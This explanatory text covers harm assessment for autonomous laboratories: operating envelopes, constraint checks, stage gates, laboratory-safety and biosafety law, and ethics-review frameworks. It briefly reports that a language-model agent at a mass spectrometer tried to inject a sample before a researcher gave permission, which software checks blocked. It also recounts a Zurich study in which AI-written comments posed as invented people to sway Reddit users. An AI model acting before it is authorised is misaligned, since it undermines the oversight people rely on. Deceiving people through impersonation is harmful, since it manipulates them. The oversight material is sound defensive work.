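# Participatory and iterative harm assessment for autonomous scientific experimentation

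## What autonomous experimentation is and why its harms need repeated assessment

Autonomous experimentation is research in which a machine uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, then runs it without waiting for a person. A self-driving laboratory does this by connecting automated equipment to a planner, the software that chooses each experiment. The planner can be a statistical optimiser or an agent built on a language model. People still set the goal, and the series of experiments the machine runs to pursue it is called a campaign.

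Autonomous experimentation began before it had that name. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, describe a system from 1982 that adjusted its own solvent mixture to separate organic compounds better. They date the first published example that optimised chemical reactions to 1988. It used a robotic arm and a spectrophotometer to improve reactions between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules by adjusting the quantity of acid or the reaction time. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the modern design to Eve, a machine that King's team built to look for drug compounds and described in 2015. Most published systems are used in chemistry and materials science to find the best settings for a process. Biology has fewer, partly because its experiments take longer and unattended cultures are prone to contamination.

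### The closed loop

Picture a university laboratory near housing that screens flammable solvents with an AI planner and a robot arm. It makes 50,000 runs a year and works unattended at night. This invented laboratory, the example laboratory from here on, goes through the same steps in every run:

1. The planner chooses an experiment, for instance an untried blend of two solvents. Many planners use Bayesian optimisation: a statistical model predicts the result of each untried experiment, along with the uncertainty of that prediction, and the planner takes the one with the best prospect of improving on the results so far.
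2. Software turns the choice into a protocol, a list of volumes, times and movements that the equipment can follow.
3. The robot arm executes the protocol.
4. Instruments measure the outcome.
5. The planner updates its model with the new result.
6. The cycle repeats until the campaign reaches its goal, the budget runs out or a person stops it.

At 50,000 runs a year, a new run begins every ten and a half minutes on average, day and night, so nobody could review each one. Instead, people approve an operating envelope in advance, which sets the limits on materials, quantities, conditions and powers within which the planner may choose without new approval.

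According to King, laboratory automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when the selection and interpretation of experiments form a closed loop. The loop does not have to make anything. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), for example, applies the term "self-driving laboratory" to a cycle that selects each new measurement based on prior observations.

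### An agent at a mass spectrometer

A system at the University of Toronto shows the extent and limits of what can be delegated in such a loop. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team connected an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5 to an instrument for liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. The instrument separates the compounds in a sample and helps to identify them by mass. The chemists wanted to know which oxidant produces the most of a particular azo compound, one of a family that includes many dyes. They used a 28-well plate to test six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

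In each cycle, the agent read the objective, the results so far and the remaining budget, then requested one well. Software outside the agent's control checked that the well and method were on the approved lists and that the budget allowed another injection. The instrument then ran the sample. When a background program detected the finished file, it started a new turn, in which the agent interpreted the signals, recorded a result and picked the next well.

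People did the rest of the work. Chemists reviewed the set of oxidants the agent had proposed, and the team pipetted, filtered and loaded every sample by hand. A researcher gave a single approval covering the objective, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of wells, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. After that, no injection within the campaign needed its own approval. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

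The campaign gave usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate gave the strongest response, more than ten times that of any other oxidant. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software also ranked it first, and three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product sound. The software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, including an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission.

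The agent had less freedom in the physical run than this may suggest. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked it to cover every well, so the agent decided only the order and the repeats. Liu and colleagues therefore tested its choice of wells by replaying the archived data in 23 simulated campaigns. With a budget of eight or more injections, it always found the best well, typically at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one plate, and random choice is a weak baseline.

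The findings about limitations are more useful for assessing harm. Covering every well required raising the cap from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, outside the approval step. Nobody tried the emergency stop during the run. The checks controlled which requests reached the instrument, but they did not screen experiments for chemical danger.

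### Levels of autonomy, and laboratories at a distance

Tobias and Wahab describe five levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Name | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with defined laboratory tasks | Liquid-handling robots |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Takes over at least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
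| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Interprets its results and designs the next round; people step in for anomalies | A mobile robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in 8 days |
| 4 | High autonomy | Also revises the hypotheses that people gave it | Adam, which studied yeast genes, and Eve |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Carries out the whole scientific method from a high-level goal | None by July 2025 |

They also report a second scale, which scores hardware and software separately. Hardware autonomy measures how much of the physical work is done without people. Software autonomy depends on who sets the range of possible experiments and who picks from it. The Toronto agent would be at about Level 3 on that scale, because it repeatedly picked experiments from a range that people had fixed and used a single automated instrument. Neither scale measures danger, so a Level 3 laboratory full of flammable solvents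 can do more damage than a Level 4 laboratory growing yeast.

Automation alone does not make a laboratory autonomous. High-throughput laboratories process samples very fast, but *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) points out that human experts often design the full set of experiments or fix it at the start. In a cloud laboratory, subscribers send experiments as code to a distant facility, where robots run them and technicians do the tasks that are too hard to automate. If the subscriber is a person with a fixed plan, the laboratory is remote but not autonomous. The subscriber may also be planning software. In the SAMPLE project, reported in 2024, software in a university laboratory chose which enzyme variants to try next, and a commercial cloud laboratory made and tested them. This arrangement complicates any assessment, because the people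 who choose the experiments and the people who live near the laboratory that runs them may be in different countries.

Universities and public laboratories built most of the early systems. Industry is now a primary builder too, according to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It notes that the start-up Lila Sciences has assembled roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories. On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced that it would commit up to $100 million to a programme that uses Lila's laboratories to look for coolants, fuels and packaging coatings (Newsroom America, *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials*, 2026). Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October, describes agents that work with laboratory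 robots to design molecules that bind to cancer targets. Universities are still building systems too, and *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) reported one in November.

### Hazard, harm, risk and mitigation

A hazard is something that could cause harm. In the example laboratory, the solvents are a hazard, and so is the internet connection if the planner can use it. Harm is damage to people, property, the environment, social life or the scientific record. Examples include burns to a technician, smoke in the neighbouring flats, and a published result that relied on the contents of a mislabelled bottle.

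Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A solvent poses little risk in a closed steel cabinet and much more in an open vessel beside a hot motor. A mitigation makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, a sensor that cuts the power when it detects vapour makes a fire less likely, and smaller bottles on the bench limit how far it can spread. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

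Autonomy can raise the risk without adding a new hazard. The example laboratory could hold the same solvents and the same arm with a chemist in the room, but the chemist would smell a leak, and at night nobody is there to notice one. Maffettone and colleagues make this point about equipment faults and poor maintenance generally. These are ordinary laboratory problems, but the absence of regular human supervision removes a check that used to catch them.

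### The proposal to look early and often

The same paper contains the proposal that the rest of this subject builds on. It grew out of discussions at a conference in September 2022 and drew on people who develop and use self-driving laboratories. Maffettone and colleagues warn that without careful planning, broad consultation, competent execution and continuing adaptation, the long-term harms of the technology might outweigh its benefits. They accept that nobody can anticipate every complication. Exploring possible problems "early and frequently", together with solutions and mitigations, could still reduce what those problems are expected to cost. They sort the problems into five groups:

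- **Destructive capability.** Cheaper and more accessible experiments could help malicious people to develop biological, chemical or nuclear materials, and outsiders could hijack a poorly secured laboratory.
- **Neglect and AI failure.** Contamination, bad storage or a malfunction could create something harmful by accident, and a planner that misreads a request could mix volatile substances.
- **Social and political effects.** Automation could bring unemployment, poorer mental health and a weaker sense of community, and then a political backlash.
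- **Environmental damage.** More experiments could mean more carbon emissions and more chemical harm to local ecosystems.
- **Unequal effects.** Money and research prestige could gather among groups that are already privileged.

To address social effects, developers are asked to work with economists, historians, social activists and the people the technology is likely to affect. They are also asked to keep monitoring these effects afterwards, because no one can predict how a complex society will behave.

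This recommendation rests on reasoning rather than a trial. It does not specify how often to assess harms, who should convene the consultation, or what a laboratory would have to change in response to a finding. None of the five groups on the list directly covers damage to the scientific record, although Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a published correction that withdrew the novelty claims of a well-known autonomous materials laboratory.

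### The Collingridge dilemma

Harms should be assessed early and often, rather than in one thorough study, because of the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, people have invested in it and formed habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

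The example laboratory faces this problem on a small scale. Before the university buys the robot arm, it can still pick another building, rule out the most volatile solvents or forbid night running, but it has no record of which blends the planner selects most often or how often the arm drops a vial. A year later it has data from 50,000 runs, but changes are harder because the room has been fitted out, the grant has deadlines and doctoral students' theses depend on the machine.

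Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and preferred decisions that people can easily correct later. Repeated assessment follows that advice by splitting one large decision into smaller ones, each using what was learned since the last, while some changes are still easy to make. Self-driving laboratories suit this approach in one respect, because software can log every run and staff can remove a solvent from the planner's permitted list in minutes. But moving the laboratory away from housing would take years, so questions about the site belong in the first round, before anyone signs a lease. Assessors can revisit questions about the planner in later rounds.

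Harms need repeated assessment because the system being assessed keeps changing. The Toronto researcher altered a limit within half an hour of approving it. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system that changes much more. It develops the robot skills, workflows and equipment layouts that a new experiment needs, while researchers set the goals and approve the plans. A safety review of what the robots could do in January might miss most of what they do in June. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues limited their roadmap to two years because they expected a longer one to be obsolete before anyone could act on it.

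Repeated assessment works by learning from small failures, so however often it is done, it is not enough for harms that can't be undone. If a fire reaches the flats in the first month, or a recipe for a toxin gets out, the next assessment comes too late. Such harms call for restrictions before the first run. Rare events are also hard to assess through repetition, because a year without a fire is only weak evidence that the next year will pass without one.

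Staff may also identify a harm without having the power to prevent it. They may conclude in the third year that running the laboratory at night is unsafe, and find that the university will not give it up. Repeated assessment helps with the foresight half of Collingridge's dilemma, but it helps with the control half only if someone with authority over the laboratory has agreed beforehand to act on the findings. Even monthly assessments of a single laboratory could miss harms such as lost jobs and concentrated wealth, which would come from many laboratories together.

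## Setting the scope and finding the rules that apply

Assessors have to decide what they are assessing before anyone can list hazards or ask neighbours about them. In an ordinary laboratory, they usually assess the experiment. A chemist writes a procedure and a safety officer approves it. An autonomous laboratory cannot work this way, partly because of the number of runs, but also because the planner chooses tomorrow's experiments from today's results, so there is no list of experiments to review at the time of approval. Reviewers can examine the operating envelope instead, because people write it in advance.

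Suppose the example laboratory lets its planner blend two or three solvents from a list of ten. That allows 45 pairs and 120 trios, and a chemist can check all 165 for dangerous reactions. The 50,000 runs a year then use these same combinations, varying only the proportions and conditions. Reviewers should judge the envelope by the worst run it permits, because a planner that optimises results may choose runs at the limits of what is allowed. They should also check what builds up over many runs, such as vapour and waste, which a review of single experiments would miss.

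### An envelope for the example laboratory

| Limit | Staff present, 08:00 to 20:00 | Unattended, 20:00 to 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents | Ten named solvents, including ethanol, acetone and ethyl acetate, in blends of two or three; no diethyl ether, no oxidisers | Only combinations that staff have already watched by day |
| Volume | 5 ml per run, 500 ml on the bench | The same |
| Temperature | Up to 40 °C | Up to 25 °C, with the heater off |
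| Network access | Read-only access to one chemical database | No outside connection |
| Purchasing | The planner drafts orders for listed solvents; a person places them | None |
| Power to change these limits | None | None |

The laboratory makes about 68 runs in a twelve-hour night, using about 340 ml of solvent, so the bench never needs to hold more than 500 ml. The temperature cap slows evaporation but leaves a fire hazard, because ethanol, acetone and ethyl acetate all give off vapour that can ignite at room temperature.

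People will want to change the limits and need a proper way to do it, which the Toronto researcher lacked. In the example laboratory, a named person approves each change, and the software records the old limit, the new limit and the reason.

Software also has to enforce the limits. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from researchers in China, represents the laboratory's state as a list of numbers, *x*, such as temperatures, volumes and positions. Each limit becomes a function *c*(*x*), and the laboratory is inside its envelope only while every such function is at or below zero. The function is *T* − 40 for the 40 °C cap and *V* − 500 for the bench stock. Before each run, the software locks the equipment and simulates the whole sequence to check whether it would break a limit at any point. It sends the commands to the hardware only if the sequence passes. *Semantic Representation for Agentic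 Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a similar check that covers container capacity, clearances, stirring speed and chemical compatibility.

A plan can pass this check and still go wrong, for instance if a heater overshoots. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, a rule that tightens as the system nears a limit. For a heater with a 40 °C limit, the rule could restrict warming to *γ*(40 − *T*) °C a minute, where *T* is the current temperature and *γ* sets how quickly it may approach the limit. If *γ* is 0.1, the temperature may rise by 1 °C a minute at 30 °C but only 0.2 °C a minute at 38 °C. If the planner's command would exceed that rate, the controller makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule.

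These guarantees depend on the sensors and the model of the laboratory. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile robot chemists, warns that a robot may not notice a spill or a dropped vial. Some limits should therefore cover the state of the room as well as the run. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) proposes running a program only when the live state of the laboratory meets each device's conditions, such as that a heated plate has cooled. The example laboratory could require a working extraction fan and a clear bench before every run. If sensors fail completely or an unknown reaction starts, there may be no stated limit that applies. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) calls for the system to shut down safely in such cases.

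### Grading the scrutiny

Not every envelope deserves the same effort. The Oak Ridge roadmap of July 2026 offers a principle for deciding: Ferreira da Silva and colleagues argue that how freely an agent may act should depend on what the action would cost, how risky it is and whether anyone could undo it. They would extend that freedom only as the agent builds up a record of reliability that others can check. They do not turn this into a scale. A laboratory could make one by scoring four things from 1 to 3:

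- Hazard: 1 for minor injury or broken equipment at worst, 2 for serious harm to a few people, 3 for many deaths or damage to an ecosystem.
- Reach: 1 if harm would stay in the laboratory, 2 if it could affect the neighbours, 3 if it could affect the wider public or environment.
- Reversibility: 1 if staff could undo the harm, 2 if they could stop it but not undo it, 3 if it could keep growing after the experiment stops.
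- Autonomy: 1 if a person approves each run, 2 if the machine chooses while staff watch, 3 if it chooses while nobody watches.

The grade is the autonomy score plus the highest of the hazard, reach and reversibility scores. We use the highest score because an average would let a mild hazard offset a harm that nobody can undo. If the grade is 3 or less, the head of the laboratory can approve the envelope. If it is 4, the envelope goes to the institution's safety or ethics committee. If it is 5 or 6, independent reviewers examine the envelope and affected parties give their views before the first run.

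| System | Hazard | Reach | Reversibility | Autonomy | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent screening by day | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Solvent screening at night | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Modified soil bacteria in sealed chambers, staff present | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A language model that tries to change strangers' minds online | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The example laboratory's solvents are graded one level higher when no staff are present, so it needs outside review and must consult its neighbours before it runs at night. The bacteria score high because they could multiply if they escaped. Scores for work on living organisms vary a great deal, though, and the baker's yeast that King's robot Adam studied would score lower. The online study uses no dangerous materials, but it acts directly on members of the public who may not know they are in an experiment.

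The scores are judgements, and adding them up is only a way to sort systems. Two panels could score the same system differently, so each should write down its reasons and choose the higher score when in doubt.

The roadmap's principle also applies to single actions within one laboratory. The example planner can pick the next blend on its own, because a poor choice wastes only 5 ml of solvent. But a person should decide whether to restart after a vapour alarm, using a reading from a meter the planner does not control, since Ferreira da Silva and colleagues advise checking high-consequence actions against independent measurements.

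### Planned stage gates

A stage gate is a planned point at which work stops until the laboratory has met stated conditions. The funder of SPICE, a British geoengineering project, used one to decide whether a field test could go ahead. The example laboratory has three. Before work begins, the university sets the conditions for each gate and names the person who signs for it.

Before the arm handles any solvent, the team runs the whole system in simulation. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, recommend using simulation to test the layout, the arm's reach, collision margins, safety interlocks and recovery from errors. The team should also send the software a set of forbidden requests and confirm that it refuses every one. Since a simulation contains only the hazards somebody thought to model, the first physical runs use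 water.

The gate before unattended running needs much more evidence. *Safe-SDL* sets out six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, and lets a system move from constant human monitoring to bounded autonomy after enough runs without an incident, typically hundreds. That is too few for the example laboratory, which does 50,000 runs a year and would finish 300 in little more than two days. If those 300 runs passed without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, or about 500 incidents a year. To show by this method that incidents happen less than once a year, the laboratory would need about 150,000 incident-free runs, which would take three years.

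A clean record can therefore rule out frequent faults but not rare fires. The team has to cause faults on purpose, with staff standing by: stop the fan, cut the power, place an empty vial where the arm does not expect one, expose the vapour sensor to a test gas and press the emergency stop. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia call for a formal safety case before a system runs unattended. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the example laboratory, the safety case would include the results of these tests and the name of the person who answers alarms at night.

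Remote access comes last because it lets people who have never seen the room direct work inside it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite proposals that cloud laboratories should verify their customers, as companies that make synthetic DNA already do. They also favour permissions that last for a single action over credentials that remain valid. Before allowing remote access, the laboratory should show that it can identify every user, that remote requests pass through the same checks as local ones, and that staff on site can cut the connection.

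Even after a system passes a gate, *Safe-SDL* automatically moves it back to a lower level of autonomy if an incident occurs. Other unplanned events can also reopen the assessment.

### Laboratory-safety law in the United States and Britain

Few existing rules were written for AI planners. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes people know the risks of their work and can control them, and that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. For AI that controls physical processes, such as self-driving cars, regulators tend to require testing and certification before use. Laboratory planners face no equivalent requirement, so the duties fall on employers and institutions under older law.

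In the United States, the main rule is the Laboratory Standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan, review it at least once a year and specify which operations need prior approval. An operating envelope fits easily into such a plan. But the standard protects only employees, not neighbours or students who are not on the payroll. It does not apply to state universities unless their state runs an OSHA-approved scheme. Fire codes and environmental law cover some of what the standard leaves out.

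British law goes further. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect, so far as is reasonably practicable, other people whom their work may affect, including students and people in nearby flats. Two sets of regulations from 2002 add detail, COSHH for substances that damage health and DSEAR for those that can burn or explode. Both require an assessment before work starts and a review when the work changes significantly. Neither specifies whether a planner's choice of an untried blend counts as a significant change. Assessing the whole envelope largely avoids the question, because only a change to its limits then counts as a change.

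Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia suggest that regulators may one day revise exposure limits for laboratories staffed only by robots. Revised limits would not help much here, because technicians still enter the laboratory to refill bottles and clear up breakages.

### Robots and AI in the European Union

If the example laboratory were in the EU, its robot arm would come under machinery law. A new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, according to the European Parliament. It excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The older directive has a very similar exclusion, which the European Commission's guide limits to equipment that a laboratory stops using when a particular project ends. An arm used for one campaign after another probably does not qualify for the exclusion.

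The AI Act has a wider exemption for AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A planner that the university wrote for its own solvent research would fall outside the Act. The university would lose this exemption if it also used the planner to check factory products. The company behind a general-purpose language model does not become exempt just because a laboratory uses the model as a planner. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before an AI system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

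EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July this year makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The Commission must still add the detailed health and safety requirements, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. These provisions would apply to a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a hand, but probably not to a planner whose only job is to choose the next blend. The university's own assessment therefore has to cover that choice.

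### Rules for work on living organisms

EU law regulates contained work separately from release into the environment. Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, including yeast, viruses and cells in culture. Users assess the risks of each activity and assign it to one of four classes. Activities in the two highest classes need the authorities' consent before work begins. Users must review the assessment if they have reason to think it is no longer right, and tell the authorities about changes that could significantly affect the risk. For an autonomous laboratory, the assessment should therefore describe every modification the planner may choose and base the class on the most dangerous one. Member states may consult the public about contained use but do not have to.

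Directive 2001/18/EC governs deliberate release, including field trials. Each trial needs an environmental risk assessment and official consent, and under this directive governments must consult the public. Neither directive specifically addresses software that chooses the next modification.

American policy on high-risk biology has been unsettled since May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts that a broad set of rules was due to take effect on 6 May. The day before, an executive order required officials to revise or replace them within 120 days. The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued more than fourteen months later, on 20 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research,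 which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread, infect new hosts or resist treatment, and that could seriously damage society. Research that might have such a result can receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it.

Several provisions matter for autonomous laboratories:

- The ban covers research that achieves a dangerous result as well as research that seeks one. A planner told only to make a microbe more stable could cross the line without anyone intending it.
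- If work may meet the definition, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and notify the funder and the institution within 24 hours. A team that reads its weekend results on Monday could be too late, so the software needs its own rule for stopping and raising an alarm.
- The policy does not prohibit purely computational design unless a listed foreign entity is involved, but it does apply to a proposal to make the designed agent. In a closed loop the same system designs and makes, which leaves little room for this exception.
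- Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must check all their life-science research, whoever pays for it. Those without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, so a privately funded laboratory can lawfully decline.

Even some scientists who want stricter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Some details are still missing. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, but in late November a list of policy changes on the site of Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still showed potentially dangerous work as paused until the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets its requirements.

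The same list affects the planner's purchasing powers. By 13 July 2027, federally funded laboratories must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. By 11 October 2027, they must do the same for benchtop machines that make DNA and RNA. A biology planner should be able to draft orders for these products only to those suppliers.

Separate NIH guidelines cover ordinary genetic engineering. Institutions that receive NIH support must follow them as a condition of their grants, and must register a biosafety committee. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) proposes extending these rules to other biohazards, including unmodified organisms that cause human disease. Comments closed on 19 October, and the proposal is still a draft.

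### Ethics review when a machine keeps changing the study

Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics committee, which reads the messages, images or tasks that participants will see. In an adaptive online study, a machine generates new material in response to earlier answers. Under the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, researchers must get approval before changing an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. The study could not run if every new message counted as a change, but if none did, the committee would be approving material that nobody had described to it.

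In a study that became public in April 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to test whether the comments changed people's minds. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. According to the forum's moderators, the ethics committee had reviewed arguments based on general values, and the researchers later switched to arguments tailored to each person without going back to the committee. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

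Medicine offers a better model. In its 2019 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts trials that change as data come in, provided the researchers plan the possible changes beforehand. An ethics committee can do the same for an online study by approving a set of limits. These would list the permitted topics, the personal data the machine may use to tailor a message, the identities it may not assume, the people it must not contact and the number of messages each person may receive. They would also include the level of complaints or distress at which the study stops. The researchers would then clearly need new approval to move from general to personal arguments.

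Language is harder to limit than solvent volumes, because a message can stay on a permitted topic and still be cruel. A person should read a random sample of messages before the study starts and further samples while it runs, and participants should learn afterwards what the machine did. A related NIH draft policy, open for comment until 6 January 2027, would extend safety-monitoring plans from clinical trials to all the clinical research NIH supports.

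Companies can often avoid ethics review. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported an experiment that altered the emotional content of 689,003 people's news feeds. Cornell's review board had decided that the work did not need its approval, because Facebook ran the experiment and the Cornell researchers saw only the results. The Common Rule did not bind Facebook as a private company, and in most US states a firm can still run a self-funded adaptive study without an ethics committee.

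## Choosing an assessment framework

Safety law requires laboratories to assess their dangers, but it largely leaves universities to decide how to handle misuse, unfair effects or experiment-planning software that keeps changing. Universities and funders can borrow a procedure from several existing frameworks, though none was designed for autonomous laboratories. The frameworks differ most in how often people reassess a project and whether anyone can stop it.

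### Responsible innovation in the Human Brain Project

Responsible innovation is an approach in which researchers consider the social consequences of their work while they can still change it. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its best-known version in 2013, and the British research funder EPSRC promoted it under the acronym AREA. Researchers anticipate what their work might lead to, reflect on their aims and assumptions, engage with other people, and act on what they learn.

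The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, was one of the first large scientific projects to adopt this approach. About 500 researchers at more than 100 institutions built digital tools for studying the brain, with roughly €400 million from the European Union. The project spent 4 to 5% of its budget on research into ethics and society. *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) describes how the project's ethics team dealt with dual use, the potential for the same research to be used for both beneficial and harmful ends.

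EU funding rules treated dual use as a choice between civilian and military purposes, and allowed only civilian ones. The ethics team thought this was too narrow because image-analysis software, for instance, could also help a government watch its own citizens. In 2015 the team started work on a formal opinion that also covered political, security and intelligence uses.

In 2017 and 2018 the team held workshops in laboratories whose research seemed especially likely to raise such concerns. It limited each workshop to about 20 people, mainly doctoral students and early-career researchers, who did most of the laboratory work. The discussions were confidential and, at the scientists' suggestion, used invented scenarios resembling science fiction. These were close enough to the research to provoke a reaction without judging anyone's own project. Afterwards the teams changed how they reported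 the possible consequences of their work.

In December 2018, about halfway through the project, its directorate set up a working group on dual use. About 15 people met online for an hour every two months. Most were ethics rapporteurs. These were researchers or managers who each wrote a one-page report each year on their part of the project and discussed it with its leaders, the ethics team and an independent advisory board.

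Some of the rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues but had trouble getting useful answers. People who took "dual use" to mean military use could reply that their research had none, and others replied that misuse was very unlikely or that anything can be misused. Ulnicane and colleagues suspect that some researchers also kept quiet to protect their work. They reject checklists because they think a new science's problems emerge only through continuing discussion, though they accept that the effects of this approach are hard to measure. The working group they describe could raise concerns and recommend action, but they mention no power to halt an experiment.

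### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Reviewers at Stanford University have more leverage because they can hold up a grant. The university created the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 for AI research that ordinary ethics committees do not examine, since those committees protect the people taking part in a study rather than society at large. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, set out the process:

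1. Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes the risks to society, to particular groups and to other parts of the world, and explains how the design of the research will reduce them.
2. The funder selects proposals on scientific merit and passes the ones it wants to support to the review.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
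4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which teams must respond.
5. Those teams revise their plans in an exchange with the panel's chairs, and the panel then sends its recommendation to the funder.

The panel can recommend against a grant as a last resort, but the funder makes the final decision. Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific mitigations.

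In a later case close to autonomous chemistry, a team wanted to build software that predicts the toxicity of new chemicals, and realised that somebody could use it to find poisons. The researchers offered to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor its use. After the panel pressed them to do more, they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the panel, which started developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported this case in November 2024, when the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call still requires the statement and lists the panel's recommendation as a selection criterion.

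### What the Stanford evaluation measured

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals for further discussion, 39% of the total. Three seed proposals went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, its members raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

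Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects (66%) replied. The confidence intervals below come from Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page.

| Survey question | All respondents | Those whose proposals the panel sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Did the review influence the design of your project? | 58% yes (95% confidence interval 37 to 77%) | 67% yes |
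| Would you submit a project to it again? | 100% yes (87 to 100%) | 100% yes, even if it were voluntary |
| Did it make public criticism of your project less likely? | 73% yes | 100% yes |

Among respondents whose proposals had passed without further discussion, 37% would go through the review again only if they had to.

The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name a specific change they had made. One of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape their work but were too early in their projects to say how. Five saw no effect on their design. The last had already collected the data the panel asked about, so it was too late to change anything.

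The survey shows that researchers tolerated the review and that many found it useful. It is weak evidence that the review reduced harm, partly because there was no comparison group and nobody had recorded the researchers' attitudes or plans beforehand. Some had applied for the grant because it included the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than most researchers do. If the review influenced none of the projects that did not reply, the 58% would fall below 40%. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. Respondents may have wanted to please a university that funds and employs them, although Bernstein and colleagues used outside interviewers and withheld the raw data from an author who supervised some participants.

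Even a perfect survey of the panel's influence would not have shown whether the review made anyone safer, because a researcher can change a design without reducing harm. For example, one team planned to detect stress in people at work, and the panel worried that oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance. The team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. That would count as influence, but an employer who bought a similar device could ignore the papers.

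A stronger study would assign proposals to the review at random, ask outside experts to judge the designs without knowing which ones the panel had seen, and follow the projects for several years. Such evidence is scarce elsewhere too. AI conferences have run ethics reviews of submitted papers since at least 2021, but according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), earlier studies looked at isolated review cycles or at ethical practice in general, and did not consider whether the reviews shaped research. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that committees should look back at research as well as approve it in advance. This could let reviewers learn whether their predictions were right.

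### AI impact assessments

In an AI impact assessment, an organisation follows a documented process to consider how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. The final draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), offers guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation decides the scope and timetable, names the people responsible and sets up its own approval process.

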